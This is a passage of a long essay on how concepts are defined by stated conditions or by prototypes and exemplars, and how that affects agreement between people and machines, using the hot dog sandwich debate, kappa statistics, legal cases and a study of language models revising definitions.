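# Defining concepts by propositions or by prototypes, and what each does for agreement between people and machines

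## What it means for two agents to share a concept

An agent uses a concept to sort things into those that fall under a word and those that do not. People have concepts of birds, bachelors and sandwiches, and a program that separates spam from other mail has something that serves the same purpose. People have long specified concepts for others in two ways. One is to state the conditions that a thing has to meet, as lexicographers and legislators do. The other is to point to typical cases and include whatever is similar enough to them. Teachers, judges and companies that have people or language models label texts routinely use both. They rely on two agents with the same definition, or the same examples, to reach the same verdict on cases new to both.

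That does not always happen, and a trivial dispute can show why. Americans have argued for years over whether a hot dog is a sandwich. In Marist Poll's *The Hot Dog Debate, August 2025*, 62% of 1,542 adults said that it is not and 38% that it is. YouGov's *Accounting for taste*, a poll of 1,126 adult citizens in October 2025, found 53% against and 40% in favour. The results are closer than they look, because Marist asked which of two statements came nearer to a person's view, while 7% of YouGov's respondents took neither side. Among those who took a side, 57% said no. In the YouGov poll, 73% called a hamburger a sandwich, so at least 33% of the sample counted a hamburger as a sandwich but did not count a hot dog as one.

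People who agree on a definition can still disagree about how to read its words. Fox News' *Ruth Bader Ginsburg rules that hot dogs are sandwiches* records a television exchange between the Supreme Court justice and the host Stephen Colbert. Ginsburg first asked for a definition of a sandwich. Colbert offered two pieces of bread with almost any filling in between, as long as the filling is not more bread. Ginsburg then asked whether "two pieces" includes a roll that is cut open but not cut through. After they discussed submarine sandwiches, she ruled, "On your definition, yes it is." YouGov lists Ginsburg among the authorities who count a hot dog as a sandwich, but this slightly overstates her position, because she was applying Colbert's definition and her answer depended on how she read "two pieces".

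Suppose two people both accept the Britannica Dictionary's definition of *sandwich*, which is close to Colbert's: two pieces of bread with something between them. They still disagree about whether a hot dog is a sandwich, because one sees its hinged roll as a single piece of bread and the other sees two halves.

Two agents can also agree about a case while defining the concept differently. Merriam-Webster's definition of *sandwich* mentions a split roll, so a hot dog qualifies. A hot dog also qualifies under *Sandwiches* (2019), a New York State Department of Taxation and Finance bulletin for sellers who have to charge sales tax. Its definition covers hot and cold sandwiches of every kind, on bread, rolls, pitas, wraps "or otherwise". This is circular, so readers have to rely mostly on the long list of examples that follows, which includes both hot dogs on buns and burritos. A burrito is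 hard to fit under Merriam-Webster's slices of bread or split roll, so the lexicographers and the tax officials agree about hot dogs but probably disagree about burritos. Judges have disagreed about burritos too, according to Peters in *Are Burritos Sandwiches*. A Massachusetts judge held in 2006 that a burrito is not a sandwich, and an Indiana judge has since held that it is.

The National Hot Dog and Sausage Council's *Is A Hot Dog A Sandwich?* gives twelve reasons for saying no, but no definition of a sandwich. The reasons come from how people talk and from the customs surrounding the food. For instance, ballpark vendors don't shout "sandwich", and the sports channel ESPN doesn't broadcast sandwich-eating contests. These reasons show only that the two words are not interchangeable, which is also true of "robin" and "bird", even though a robin is a bird. But the list is reasonable evidence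 of how far a hot dog is from what people think of when they hear "sandwich", and many people seem to decide the question by making that comparison.

### Concept, extension and intension

According to Medin and Rips in *Concepts and Categories*, there is broad agreement in cognitive science that concepts are mental representations. The things that a concept picks out make up its extension. The concept's intension is the set of features that an agent takes to define it. For a sandwich, these might be having bread, having a filling and being possible to eat by hand. The category boundary separates what an agent counts as an instance of the concept from what it doesn't. Borderline cases are those near the boundary, on which competent judges differ or waver. One can compare a spam filter's or language model's classifications with a person's without settling whether machines have mental representations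 in the full sense.

"Intension" has an older use in logic that differs from its use in psychology. Hampton (2020), in *Shifting Concepts*, explains that in the tradition of the logician Gottlob Frege, a term's intension determines its extension, so the two always match. Psychologists use the words for two things they can measure: the features that people believe define a word, and the things to which those people would apply it. Measured this way, intension and extension can fail to match even within one person. *Plant Studies May Lead Us to Rethink the Concept of Behavior* describes a survey in which the biologists Levitis, Lidicker and Freund asked researchers who study behaviour to judge general statements about what is essential to behaviour, and to decide which particular phenomena are behaviour. Hampton reports that these specialists' two sets of answers frequently contradicted each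 other.

If a person's judgments about which examples are typical of a category don't always match their judgments about which features are important to it, then two people can agree about the examples and disagree about the features. In *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, Hampton and Passanisi found that students who resembled each other in which examples they judged typical of a category were no more alike than average in which features they judged important to it.

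A concept is smaller than a proposition. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, treat concepts as parts of thoughts. "Kant was a bachelor" is true, but "bachelor" by itself is neither true nor false. A proposition can still define a concept: someone is a bachelor if and only if he is adult, male and unmarried. People can accept or reject that statement, and they can sort bachelors from husbands without ever having formulated it.

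Laurence and Margolis compare sharing a concept to uttering the same sentence. Two people can utter the same sentence, even though each makes a separate noise, because the noises are of the same type. Similarly, two people can share a concept if their mental representations are of the same type. So a concept can be in the mind without being private to it. The comparison does not settle how alike two representations must be to count as the same type. Some philosophers, including Georges Rey, hold that the concept must be strictly identical. Hampton explains that, for them, if two people attached different concepts to a word, they could not disagree about any fact that depended on it, because they would be talking at cross-purposes. On this view, the two sides in the hot dog dispute share the concept but differ in their conceptions, meaning their beliefs about it.

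That may be right, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether two agents will sort the next hundred items alike, because people who share a concept in Rey's sense can have many different conceptions of it. To predict that, we need to know what form the concept takes in each agent.

### Three formats

A propositional definition is a statement of the form "x is an F if and only if conditions 1 to n hold". Each condition is necessary and together they are sufficient, so membership is all-or-nothing and no member is a better member than any other. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this view of categories goes back to Plato and Aristotle, and its best-known challenge came from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that everyday categories such as games lack defining conditions. An agent applies a definition by checking its conditions, so it needs a concept for each of them.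 For example, someone who firmly accepts that a bachelor is an unmarried man will still be unsure whether a man is a bachelor if they are unsure whether his unregistered religious wedding made him married.

A prototype is a summary of a category's typical features. Some theorists think of it as a single ideal member. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes it as a weighted list of properties. An agent scores a new thing by the properties it has and includes it in the category if the score passes a threshold. The thing needs comparatively many of the properties but no particular one, and the list may include incompatible properties, such as being served hot and being served cold. Because scores vary by degree, so does typicality, which is how good an example of its category a thing is. Most people find a robin more birdlike than a penguin, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science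 notes. Judged as a sandwich, a hot dog scores well on having bread and a filling but badly on having sliced bread and flat layers. Two people who list the same properties could still disagree about whether it is a sandwich if one gave more weight to the shape of the bread or set a higher threshold.

An agent can also remember particular cases, called exemplars, instead of a summary. It then puts a new thing in the category whose remembered cases the thing most resembles. Hampton and Passanisi mention a person who takes an unfamiliar food for a fruit because it is like one fruit they know, regardless of what features fruits have in general. Someone who has eaten many submarine sandwiches on hinged rolls remembers a close match for the hot dog, while someone raised on sliced white bread may not. Two agents can share the same cases, though they have no wording to agree on and may still differ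 over which cases a new thing resembles.

An agent can use both a definition and a prototype for the same concept, and people evidently do. Triangles have a precise definition, yet the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that people rate a triangle with three unequal sides as less typical than an equilateral one and are much more likely to deny that it is a "real" triangle. So being able to recite a definition is weak evidence that someone uses it to decide what the concept covers.

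### Agreement on wording, agreement on cases, and being right

Two agents agree on wording when they accept the same definition, and they agree on cases when they give the same verdicts on the same things. A single question can establish agreement on wording, but agreement on cases can only be sampled. New things keep turning up, and two agents who have given the same verdict a thousand times may differ on the next item. Agreement on cases still matters more for most practical purposes. For example, a shopkeeper who accepts every word of the New York bulletin but charges no tax on burritos still owes the state money.

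Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Extensions and Intensions* that neither a definition nor an example carries a whole concept from one mind to another. Someone who hears "dangerous yellow-black striped animal" may picture a giant hornet. Someone who sees one tiger and hears the word "tiger" may take it to mean any yellow thing. On this account, a definition is closer to a set of instructions for building a concept, and the listener has to supply the rest, so agreement on wording does not guarantee agreement on cases.

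Agents can agree with each other and still be wrong about the world. Two sailors who both count whales as fish agree on the case, and they agree on the wording too if both define a fish as an animal with fins that lives in the sea, but whales are not fish. This is a problem for the view that a person's definition or prototype is that person's concept. If it were, the sailors would be right about their own category and would only be using "fish" to mean something else. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* reports this as an objection by Margolis and Laurence to both theories, since people seem able to have a concept while holding false ideas about what falls under it. Yudkowsky makes the related point that we can define Mars as a huge red rocky sphere with about a tenth of Earth's mass, 50% further from the Sun than Earth is, but we still have to show that something fits that description.

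There is probably no further fact about what counts as a sandwich. Hampton remarks that there seems to be no higher authority to settle whether an avocado is a fruit or trampolining a sport. The tax office in New York rules on what counts as a sandwich, but only for sales tax. We can check the sailors against zoology, but for the hot dog we have little besides what other speakers say, so we have to rely more on a measure of agreement.

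### Measuring agreement on cases

The obvious measure is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It runs too high, because two judges who answered at random would also match on some items, and on a great many if both said yes most of the time. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It takes the agreement observed, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides the result by the most that the judges could have achieved beyond chance:

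kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges classify each of 100 foods as a sandwich or not. They agree on 80, and each says yes to 70. If their verdicts were independent, both would say yes to an item with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both would say no with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance-level agreement, and a negative value is worse than chance.

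The correction can be large. In each row below, the judges agree on 80 of 100 items, and the rows differ only in how often each judge says yes.

| Yes verdicts by each judge | Both say yes | Both say no | They differ | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 70 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 90 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0.82 | −0.11 |

The judges in the last row agree 80% of the time, but they never both reject the same item. The 80% is therefore very little evidence of whether they draw the boundary in the same place.

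Kappa also has a weakness that matters a good deal when the subject is boundaries, because it depends on which items are on the list. If the judges who each say yes to 70 items are also given 100 things that nobody would call a sandwich, such as bricks and umbrellas, both will reject all 100. They now agree on 180 items out of 200, and each says yes to 35% of the list. Chance agreement is 0.545, and kappa rises from 0.52 to 0.78, although neither judge has moved the boundary and they still differ on the same 20 foods. A kappa from a list of easy items is therefore not comparable to one from a list of borderline cases, even when the judges and the concept are the same.

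Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of judges, even if some of them skip items. It compares their observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance.

We can't tell from either number why verdicts match. Two judges may agree on what counts as a sandwich because they apply the same definition or because they have eaten the same sandwiches, and on an easy list the results would look identical. The difference should show in borderline cases. The question is which format, propositions or prototypes, leads two agents who share it to draw the same boundary in those cases too, and what else they must have in common for that to happen.

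## How a stated definition draws a boundary

An agent checks a case against each condition of a definition, then combines the answers by the definition's logical rule to get a yes or a no. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, gives an example from his jury service in London, where the charge was receiving stolen goods. The judge told the jurors they had to be sure that the accused possessed the property, that someone had previously stolen it, and that the accused knew it was stolen.

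A jury must be sure of all three conditions to convict, and it needs nothing else. The word "and" joins the conditions, but definitions can also use "or", as Merriam-Webster's definition of a sandwich does, and "not", as the usual definition of a bachelor does.

The verdict under a stated definition is f(c₁, …, cₙ), where each c is the answer on one condition and f is the rule for combining the answers. Nothing else affects the verdict, so two agents who give the same answer on every condition and use the same rule must reach the same verdict, even on cases that neither has seen before. Two agents can also reach the same verdict while disagreeing on the conditions. For example, two jurors can both acquit when one doubts that there was a theft and the other doubts that the accused knew of it.

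Mathematics comes closest to fully meeting the requirement. A number is even if and only if it is a whole number divisible by 2, and everyone who can divide by 2 will agree that 3,418 is even. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarks in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that mathematicians don't come to blows over whether someone has obeyed a rule.

Jurors can accept the same definition and still disagree about whether it applies. Suppose a man pays £40 for a £900 bicycle in a pub car park and asks no questions. Two jurors may accept these facts and the judge's wording but disagree about whether he knew the bicycle was stolen or only suspected it. They might instead disagree about the evidence, such as whether he really paid so little. A more precise definition of knowing could help with the first disagreement but not the second.

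### How disagreement spreads through the conditions

Small differences over conditions can add up. Suppose a definition has three conditions, and a thing must meet all of them. Each agent finds that each condition holds in 80% of cases. On each condition the agents differ in 5% of cases, half of them in one direction and half in the other, so both say that the condition holds in 77.5% of cases. If the conditions are independent of one another, each agent accepts 0.8³ of all cases, or 51.2%, but both accept only 0.775³, or about 46.5%. Each agent therefore accepts about 4.7% of cases that the other rejects, and the share of cases on which their verdicts differ is

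2 × (0.8³ − 0.775³) ≈ 0.093, or 9.3%.

The agents differ over at least one condition more often than that, in 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%, of cases. The extra 5% are cases where they differ over a condition but both still say no, because each finds a condition that the case fails.

The table extends the calculation to other numbers of conditions, with the same 80% and 5% for each.

| Conditions, all required | Cases each agent accepts | Verdicts that differ | Share of one agent's acceptances that the other shares | Kappa |
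|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 5.0% | 96.9% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 51.2% | 9.3% | 90.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 32.8% | 9.6% | 85.3% | 0.78 |
| 10 | 10.7% | 5.8% | 72.8% | 0.70 |

With ten conditions, the two agents disagree less often than with three, but only because both reject almost every case. When one agent accepts a case, the chance that the other rejects it is more than one in four. Adding conditions to make a definition more precise may therefore make it less reliable, unless the new conditions are easier to judge than the old ones or make the old ones easier to judge.

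The rate of disagreement also depends on how the definition combines its conditions. If meeting any one of the three were enough, the two agents would differ on only about 0.5% of cases, because a verdict would rarely depend on a single disputed condition. These estimates assume that disagreements on the three conditions are independent. With all three conditions required, verdicts would differ on at most 5% of cases if the same cases caused disagreement on every condition, and on 15% if the disagreements never overlapped and always fell on cases that clearly met the other two conditions.

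All of this assumes that both agents combine their answers logically, and people often don't. Hampton reports that 54% of one group agreed that a lift is a vehicle, while 82% of another group agreed that a lift is a machine that is also a vehicle. Anything that is both a machine and a vehicle is a vehicle, so the second figure should be no higher than the first, apart from chance differences between the groups. People make similar errors with "or". Half of the people asked agreed that a mushroom is either a fruit or a vegetable, although only 10% thought it was a vegetable and nobody thought it was a fruit. Hampton attributes these errors to people merging the features of the two concepts into one composite and comparing the thing with that, instead of checking each membership separately. A judge who takes a jury through a list of elements one at a time is presumably trying to prevent such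 errors.

### Conditions that need defining too

One way to stop agents differing over a condition is to define it. But the new definition contains words that may need defining too, and the defining has to stop somewhere. According to Laurence and Margolis, philosophers who thought that concepts were definitions traditionally stopped at undefined concepts of what we see, hear and feel. If every definition could be traced back to such concepts, agents with similar senses would have a common starting point.

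Definitions don't seem to bring concepts closer to the senses. In 1690, John Locke sketched a definition of a lie in which a speaker utters sounds that stand for ideas and combines those sounds by affirmation or negation in a way that doesn't match the ideas in the speaker's mind. Laurence and Margolis ask whether *speaker*, *affirmation* or *standing for* is any closer to the senses than *lie* is, and it's hard to see how it could be. Someone unsure whether a misleading nod is a lie will be no surer whether it is an affirmation.

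Wittgenstein has a more radical worry, because it applies even to arithmetic. In *Philosophical Investigations* he imagines a pupil who has practised continuing number series up to 1,000. The teacher asks the pupil to keep adding 2 past 1,000, and the pupil writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. The teacher objects, but the pupil sincerely believes that this continues the series in the same way. The earlier examples don't refute the pupil, since they also fit the rule "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 up to 2,000". A second rule for interpreting the first would not help, because the pupil could misread that too. If every action can be made to fit a rule on some interpretation, it seems that no rule could settle what to do.

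Wittgenstein thinks this conclusion rests on a misunderstanding. People who have been trained and belong to a community with a regular practice normally act on a rule without first choosing an interpretation. He compares a rule to a signpost. We can imagine someone who walks in the opposite direction to the one it points, but a signpost is in order if it does its job in normal circumstances. Whether it leaves room for doubt is, he says, an empirical question. Likewise, an explanation has to prevent the misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, not every misunderstanding imaginable. So the regress of definitions can end as soon as the people involved apply the rule in the same way.

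I think this is a good reply, but it concedes that a shared definition is not enough. Wittgenstein writes that for language to be a means of communication, people must agree "in judgments" as well as in definitions. He compares this to measurement. Describing a method of measuring is different from stating a result, but we would not call something measuring unless it gave fairly constant results. Williams (2024), in *The Bridge from Language to Mind*, stresses that this is not agreement in opinion. People who apply words in the same way can still disagree about politics or about whether chocolate tastes better than raspberry.

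Williams illustrates the point with the shopping order that opens Wittgenstein's book. A grocer given an order for five red apples goes to the bin labelled "apples", compares the fruit with a colour chart and counts to five. Each word has its own procedure, and two grocers will fill the same order alike only if they match colours and count in the same way. The wording of the order can't ensure this, and neither can the wording of a definition.

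### Cases that nobody foresaw

Agents who have so far applied every condition in the same way may still meet a case that their past practice does not settle. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this possibility open texture in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, explain that a word has open texture if there could be a thing for which neither the word's established use nor the other facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagines a cat that grows to a gigantic size, or one that people can revive after it dies. Nothing that English speakers have done with the word "cat" seems to settle whether such a creature is a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species.

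Waismann distinguishes open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can remove or at least reduce the vagueness by agreeing, in Shapiro and Roberts's example, to count a man as tall if and only if his height is at least 1.835 metres. Nobody can remove open texture this way, because nobody knows in advance where the gaps in a definition are. The philosopher Ben-Yami, who traces the idea to Wittgenstein, objects that Waismann seems to think only definitions draw boundaries. If training and custom draw them too, then practice can settle some cases that a definition leaves open.

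The word "mother" shows how open texture can affect agreement. For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. If one person had defined a mother as the woman who produced the egg, and another as the woman who carried the child, they would have agreed about every birth they heard of. Egg donation made it possible for these to be two different women, and the two people would then have disagreed about which one was the mother.

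Some philosophers reply to Waismann that words like "gold" are exceptions, because speakers use them for whatever kind of stuff science finds in the samples. Waismann himself had asked what we would say of a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but emitted a new sort of radiation. Chemists now define gold by its atomic number, so on their definition the answer depends on how many protons the substance's atoms have. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but point out that the philosophers' reply works only in worlds sufficiently like ours, and that it is not always clear which words people intend to use in this way.

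Their other, more practical reply is that when a new case turns up, speakers can decide it, let the word have two meanings, or coin new terms such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". Some open texture will remain, but the definition only has to be precise enough for its purpose. I find this convincing as a defence of definitions. But two groups that decide separately may well decide differently, so the reply helps agreement only if one group's decision can reach the other.

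Lawyers often face this problem. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, summarises Hart as arguing that rules have a core of clear applications and a penumbra of uncertain ones. According to a summary from Pomona College, Hart also accused some critics of exaggerating the uncertainty. Some applications of a law may be unclear, but most laws are clear enough in most cases for people to follow them easily.

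Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied with a case that appears to be in the core, in which some people want to put a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary talk, but Fuller thought that nobody could know whether this one fell under the rule without asking what the rule was for. According to Schauer, Fuller accepted that there is a penumbra but disputed that language alone fixes a core.

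Two park keepers who go by ordinary usage would both keep the truck out. Two who go by the purpose of the rule would probably both let it in, provided they agreed on the purpose. A parked truck is harmless if the purpose was to prevent accidents, but not if it was to keep the lawns free of machinery. If one keeper goes by usage and the other by purpose, they will disagree even though they agree on the rule, its purpose and the ordinary meaning of "vehicle". So agents who share a definition also need to agree on how literally to take it, or to follow the earlier decisions of the same court.

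### The search for definitions of ordinary words

Judges and legislators can at least start from a written definition, but most everyday words have none, and attempts to write one tend to fail. *Philosophical Investigations* contains the most famous example. Wittgenstein asks what board games, card games, ball games and the Olympics have in common, and tells readers to look instead of assuming that there must be something. Not all games involve competition, because patience has one player. Not all involve winning and losing, because a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it does neither. He finds a network of overlapping similarities, which he calls "family resemblances" because relatives also share build, features or temperament in various combinations. One could join all the similarities with "or" and call the result the common feature, but Wittgenstein dismisses this as playing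 with words, like insisting that something runs through a whole thread, namely the overlapping of its fibres.

Even a plain verb like "paint" is hard to define, as "game" is. Laurence and Margolis retell an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who starts with the idea that to paint something is to cover it with paint. An exploding paint factory covers bystanders with paint but doesn't paint them, so the definition needs an agent. Someone who kicks over a bucket of paint may cover their shoes without painting them, so the agent must also act intentionally. Michelangelo intentionally covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint, but Fodor says that he was painting a picture on the ceiling, not painting the ceiling. Philosophers have also struggled to define knowledge, which was traditionally defined as justified true belief. Suppose someone watches what they take to be this year's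 Wimbledon final and sees McEnroe win. The cameras have failed and the broadcaster is showing last year's match, while McEnroe is winning again. The viewer has a justified true belief that McEnroe is this year's champion, but most people would deny that the viewer knows it.

Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models carry out this sort of exchange. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a short definition for each of 20 concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs. A friend, for example, was a person you like who also likes you. A model then described a realistic case that the definition got wrong, another instance revised the definition to deal with the case, and the process repeated. The revising instance was instructed not to change the subject, make the definition trivial or just list exceptions.

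In the longest chains, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. The models saw the whole history in half of these 120 chains and only the current definition in the other half. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the definitions from 1 to 5. Its accuracy ratings rose modestly over the first two rounds and then levelled off, while its conciseness ratings fell from 4.9 to 1.7. The share of counterexamples it judged valid fell from 48% at the start to 9% at the end, so for most of the process the models were repairing faults that weren't there. Despite the instructions, the longer definitions came to look like lists of special cases. Seeing the history made little difference.

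Opus 4.5 also played both parts by itself for ten rounds, in six chains for each concept. By its own judgment, 36% of the counterexamples were valid, against 21% in the mixed chains, but the proportion again fell quickly after the first few rounds. It also varied widely by concept, at 12% for *mistake* and 55% for *neighbor*. The condition of giving up resentment was present in nearly every chain for *to forgive*, whereas the requirement to understand principles appeared and disappeared about four times per chain for *expert*.

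These ratings depend on a lenient judge. Five people, the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students, assessed 60 of Opus's counterexamples from rounds 1, 3 and 5. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus accepted 60%. A person and the model disagreed 108 times, and in 96 of those cases the person rejected the counterexample. Drucker and Mahowald therefore treat the model's validity rates as upper bounds. No person rated the accuracy of the definitions, so the finding that accuracy levelled off rests only on the model's ratings.

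The five people did not agree with each other very well either. Kappa between pairs of them ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, with an average of 0.27. Kappa between Opus and each person ranged from 0.23 to 0.46, with an average of 0.33. Opus therefore agreed with a typical rater about as well as another rater did, although it answered yes far more often. Kappa between Opus and the majority verdict was higher, at 0.42, but a majority vote smooths out individual quirks, so this doesn't show that Opus was better than the people at judging counterexamples.

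Raters had to decide both whether the case fell under the concept and whether the definition covered it. They could disagree on either, so these kappas don't isolate how well people agree when they apply a definition. Both kinds of disagreement appear in the comments. One about the concept concerned children's make-believe without fixed rules, which four of the five people thought was not a game, while Opus classified it as one. In another case, a definition of *accuse* mentioned saying that someone did something wrong, and the proposed counterexample was a mother telling her child "You left the milk out again". Three people thought it was a good counterexample, one thought the definition handled it correctly, and one found the definition ambiguous.

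All five people and Opus accepted that a stressed professional who doesn't enjoy poker is still playing a game, which refutes the definition of a game as an activity done for fun. They all rejected a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away as a counterexample, because two miles can count as "close proximity" in the country. The definition survived this case because its condition is vague. Readers must decide for themselves what counts as close, so they could draw the boundary in different places.

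The study shows that patching a definition can make it much longer without making it noticeably better. By the arithmetic above, the extra conditions could also leave readers more room to disagree, though the study did not test this by having people sort the same cases with the short and long versions. Nor does the study show that ordinary words cannot be defined. Newer models have replaced all four that it tested, and the researchers did not ask people to play the same game for comparison. They note that human philosophers have improved their analyses over long periods, as with causation, and that Bernard Suits defended a definition of games in 1978.

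### Definitions made for a purpose

Defenders of definitions can reply that a definition doesn't have to match ordinary use. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word *explication* for a definition proposed for a particular theoretical purpose. Justin D'Ambrosio explains in *Clouds and conceptual analysis* that the test of an explication is what it allows people to do, not whether it captures every case they would intuitively include. Wittgenstein allows for such definitions too. He says that nobody has drawn the boundary of "game", but that we can draw one for a special purpose, just as we could stipulate that one pace is 75 centimetres. He adds only that people could use paces perfectly well before that.

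D'Ambrosio came to the subject after defining manipulation as intentional, covertly non-cooperative influence. Audiences objected that people can manipulate others unintentionally, or that his definition was wrong in some other way, and the literature already contained about 20 rival definitions. He concluded that English usage is compatible with many definitions of the word, which agree on most ordinary cases and differ on unusual ones. On this view, people have to choose whether manipulation can be unintentional, so unintentional cases aren't counterexamples to his definition.

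If that is right, people can also agree only in words. D'Ambrosio's example is two people who agree that we need to "save democracy" but mean different things by it, which the philosopher Steffen Koch calls merely verbal agreement. People can avoid this by saying which definition they are using. This won't settle which definition is best, but it lets others apply the same conditions and see where their own would give a different answer.

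Similarly, in 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted on a definition of "planet" that made Pluto a dwarf planet. Hampton points out that the vote changed both the definition and the set of things astronomers call planets. Waismann once gave a different definition of "planet" as a stock example, "a heavenly body revolving round the sun", but that would include asteroids and exclude the planets of other stars.

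However, an explication produces agreement only among people who adopt it, and the word usually keeps its everyday meaning for everyone else. An astronomer and a child who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may not disagree about Pluto itself. The astronomer is applying the conditions adopted by the International Astronomical Union, while the child may be comparing Pluto with the other planets and finding it similar.

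## How similarity to typical cases draws a boundary

A child who calls Pluto a planet because it looks like the others can do so without a definition, but still needs something to compare Pluto with and a way to decide how much resemblance is enough. People tend to agree more about typical cases than about where that limit lies. In *Concepts as Prototypes*, Hampton cites a 1969 finding by Berlin and Kay that people agree more about the best example of a colour, such as the reddest red, than about where red stops and orange begins.

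Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested whether everyday categories have the overlapping similarities that Wittgenstein saw in games. They took 20 members of each of six categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. They asked 400 students to list the attributes of six objects each, with 90 seconds per object. In four of the categories only one attribute applied to all 20 members, and in the other two none did. Even the shared attributes were not much use for drawing a boundary, because they also applied to things outside the category, as "you eat it" is true of bread as well as fruit.

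Each attribute scored one point for every category member that had it, and an object's total was the sum of its attributes' scores. Objects that had more in common with the rest of their category therefore got higher totals. Ranking the objects by total gave almost the same order as ranking them by other people's typicality ratings. The rank correlations ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would mean an identical order.

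The same data may explain why people expect a definition to exist. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. For fruit, the figures were 16 and none. Rosch and Mervis think people who hear a category's name picture its best examples, which do have a lot in common, and assume the rest of the category has the same things in common.

Correlations like these can't show what causes what, because the students had known the words for years. Rosch and Mervis therefore also made up categories of letter strings. Strings that shared more letters with the rest of their category were easier to learn, quicker to identify and rated as more typical. But Hampton notes that Rosch warned in 1978 against inferring from such effects that people represent concepts as prototypes, and that she doubted they do. We need an exact rule to see what would follow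 if they did.

### The nearest prototype

Suppose that things are points in a similarity space, whose dimensions are the respects in which an agent compares them. The distance between a thing x and a prototype P is then

d(x, P) = w₁(x₁ − p₁)² + w₂(x₂ − p₂)² + … + wₙ(xₙ − pₙ)²

Here n is the number of dimensions, x₁ is the thing's position on dimension 1, and p₁ is the prototype's position on it. The attention weight w₁ sets how much that dimension counts, and the weights add up to 1. The agent chooses the category whose prototype is closest to the thing.

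If there is only one category to consider, the agent needs a similarity threshold instead of a rival prototype. On Hampton's account, borderline cases are those close to the threshold. This would explain why the students in *Natural categories* (1978) agreed that chairs are furniture but disagreed about less typical items such as bookends.

People can sometimes put a rule of this kind into words. The American Psychiatric Association's 1994 manual, DSM-IV, defined disorders by how many symptoms from a list a patient has. "At least four of these six features" is a proposition, although writing it out with "and" and "or" takes 15 combinations of four features. People usually don't state how much each feature counts, and changing those weights can move the boundary a long way.

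Take two people, Ana and Ben, who have the same prototypes for "cup" and "bowl". They compare vessels on two dimensions, each running from 0 to 4: x is how wide the vessel is for its height, and y is how far people use it for food instead of drink. The typical cup is at (0, 0) and the typical bowl at (4, 4). Ana gives both dimensions a weight of 0.5, so her boundary is where

0.5x² + 0.5y² = 0.5(x − 4)² + 0.5(y − 4)²

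The squared terms cancel, leaving x + y = 4. Ben cares more about shape and uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The same steps give him the boundary 0.8x + 0.2y = 2.

Now show them a wide, shallow vessel that a café uses almost entirely for coffee, at (3, 0.5).

| | Distance to cup | Distance to bowl | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4.625 | 6.625 | cup |
| Ben | 7.25 | 3.25 | bowl |

Ana's and Ben's boundaries are straight lines that cross at (2, 2). The region between the lines consists of two triangles, each with a base of 1.5, a height of 2 and an area of 1.5. Ana and Ben disagree about every vessel in those triangles, which cover 3 of the square's 16 units of area, or 18.75%. If vessels are spread evenly over the square, Ana and Ben each call half of them cups, and kappa is 0.625.

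Ana and Ben could go a long time without noticing their disagreement. They agree about every vessel within 2.4 units of either prototype, measured with a ruler on the square, so comparing notes on typical cups and bowls would not reveal it. They would disagree much more if Ana looked only at use and Ben only at shape. They would then disagree on half of the square, and kappa would be 0. In a real kitchen most vessels are probably close to one prototype or the other, so disagreements would be rarer than these figures suggest.

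To agree on a category's boundary, people with the same prototypes and the same weights may also need to share knowledge of how much its members vary. Hampton mentions a sphere halfway in size between a basketball and a watermelon. It is more likely to be a watermelon, because watermelons vary in size and basketballs hardly do. A prototype that records only the average size leaves out this variation, but someone who remembers individual watermelons knows about it.

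### Comparison with remembered cases

Some experiments seem to show that people extract an average from the examples they see. *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) summarises experiments in which people learned to sort variations on a central pattern without seeing the pattern itself. When they were later shown the pattern, they classified it about as quickly and accurately as the examples they had studied, and better than other new examples. After several days, they had forgotten more about the studied examples than about the central pattern.

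Medin and Schaffer argued that memory for individual cases alone might explain both results. A pattern in the middle of a category resembles many of the cases a person has studied, so it should be easy to classify even if the person has never worked out an average.

Robert Nosofsky generalised their model in the 1980s. In the usual version, the similarity between a new thing i and a remembered case j is

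s(i, j) = exp(−c × d(i, j))

where d(i, j) = w₁|i₁ − j₁| + w₂|i₂ − j₂| + … + wₙ|iₙ − jₙ|

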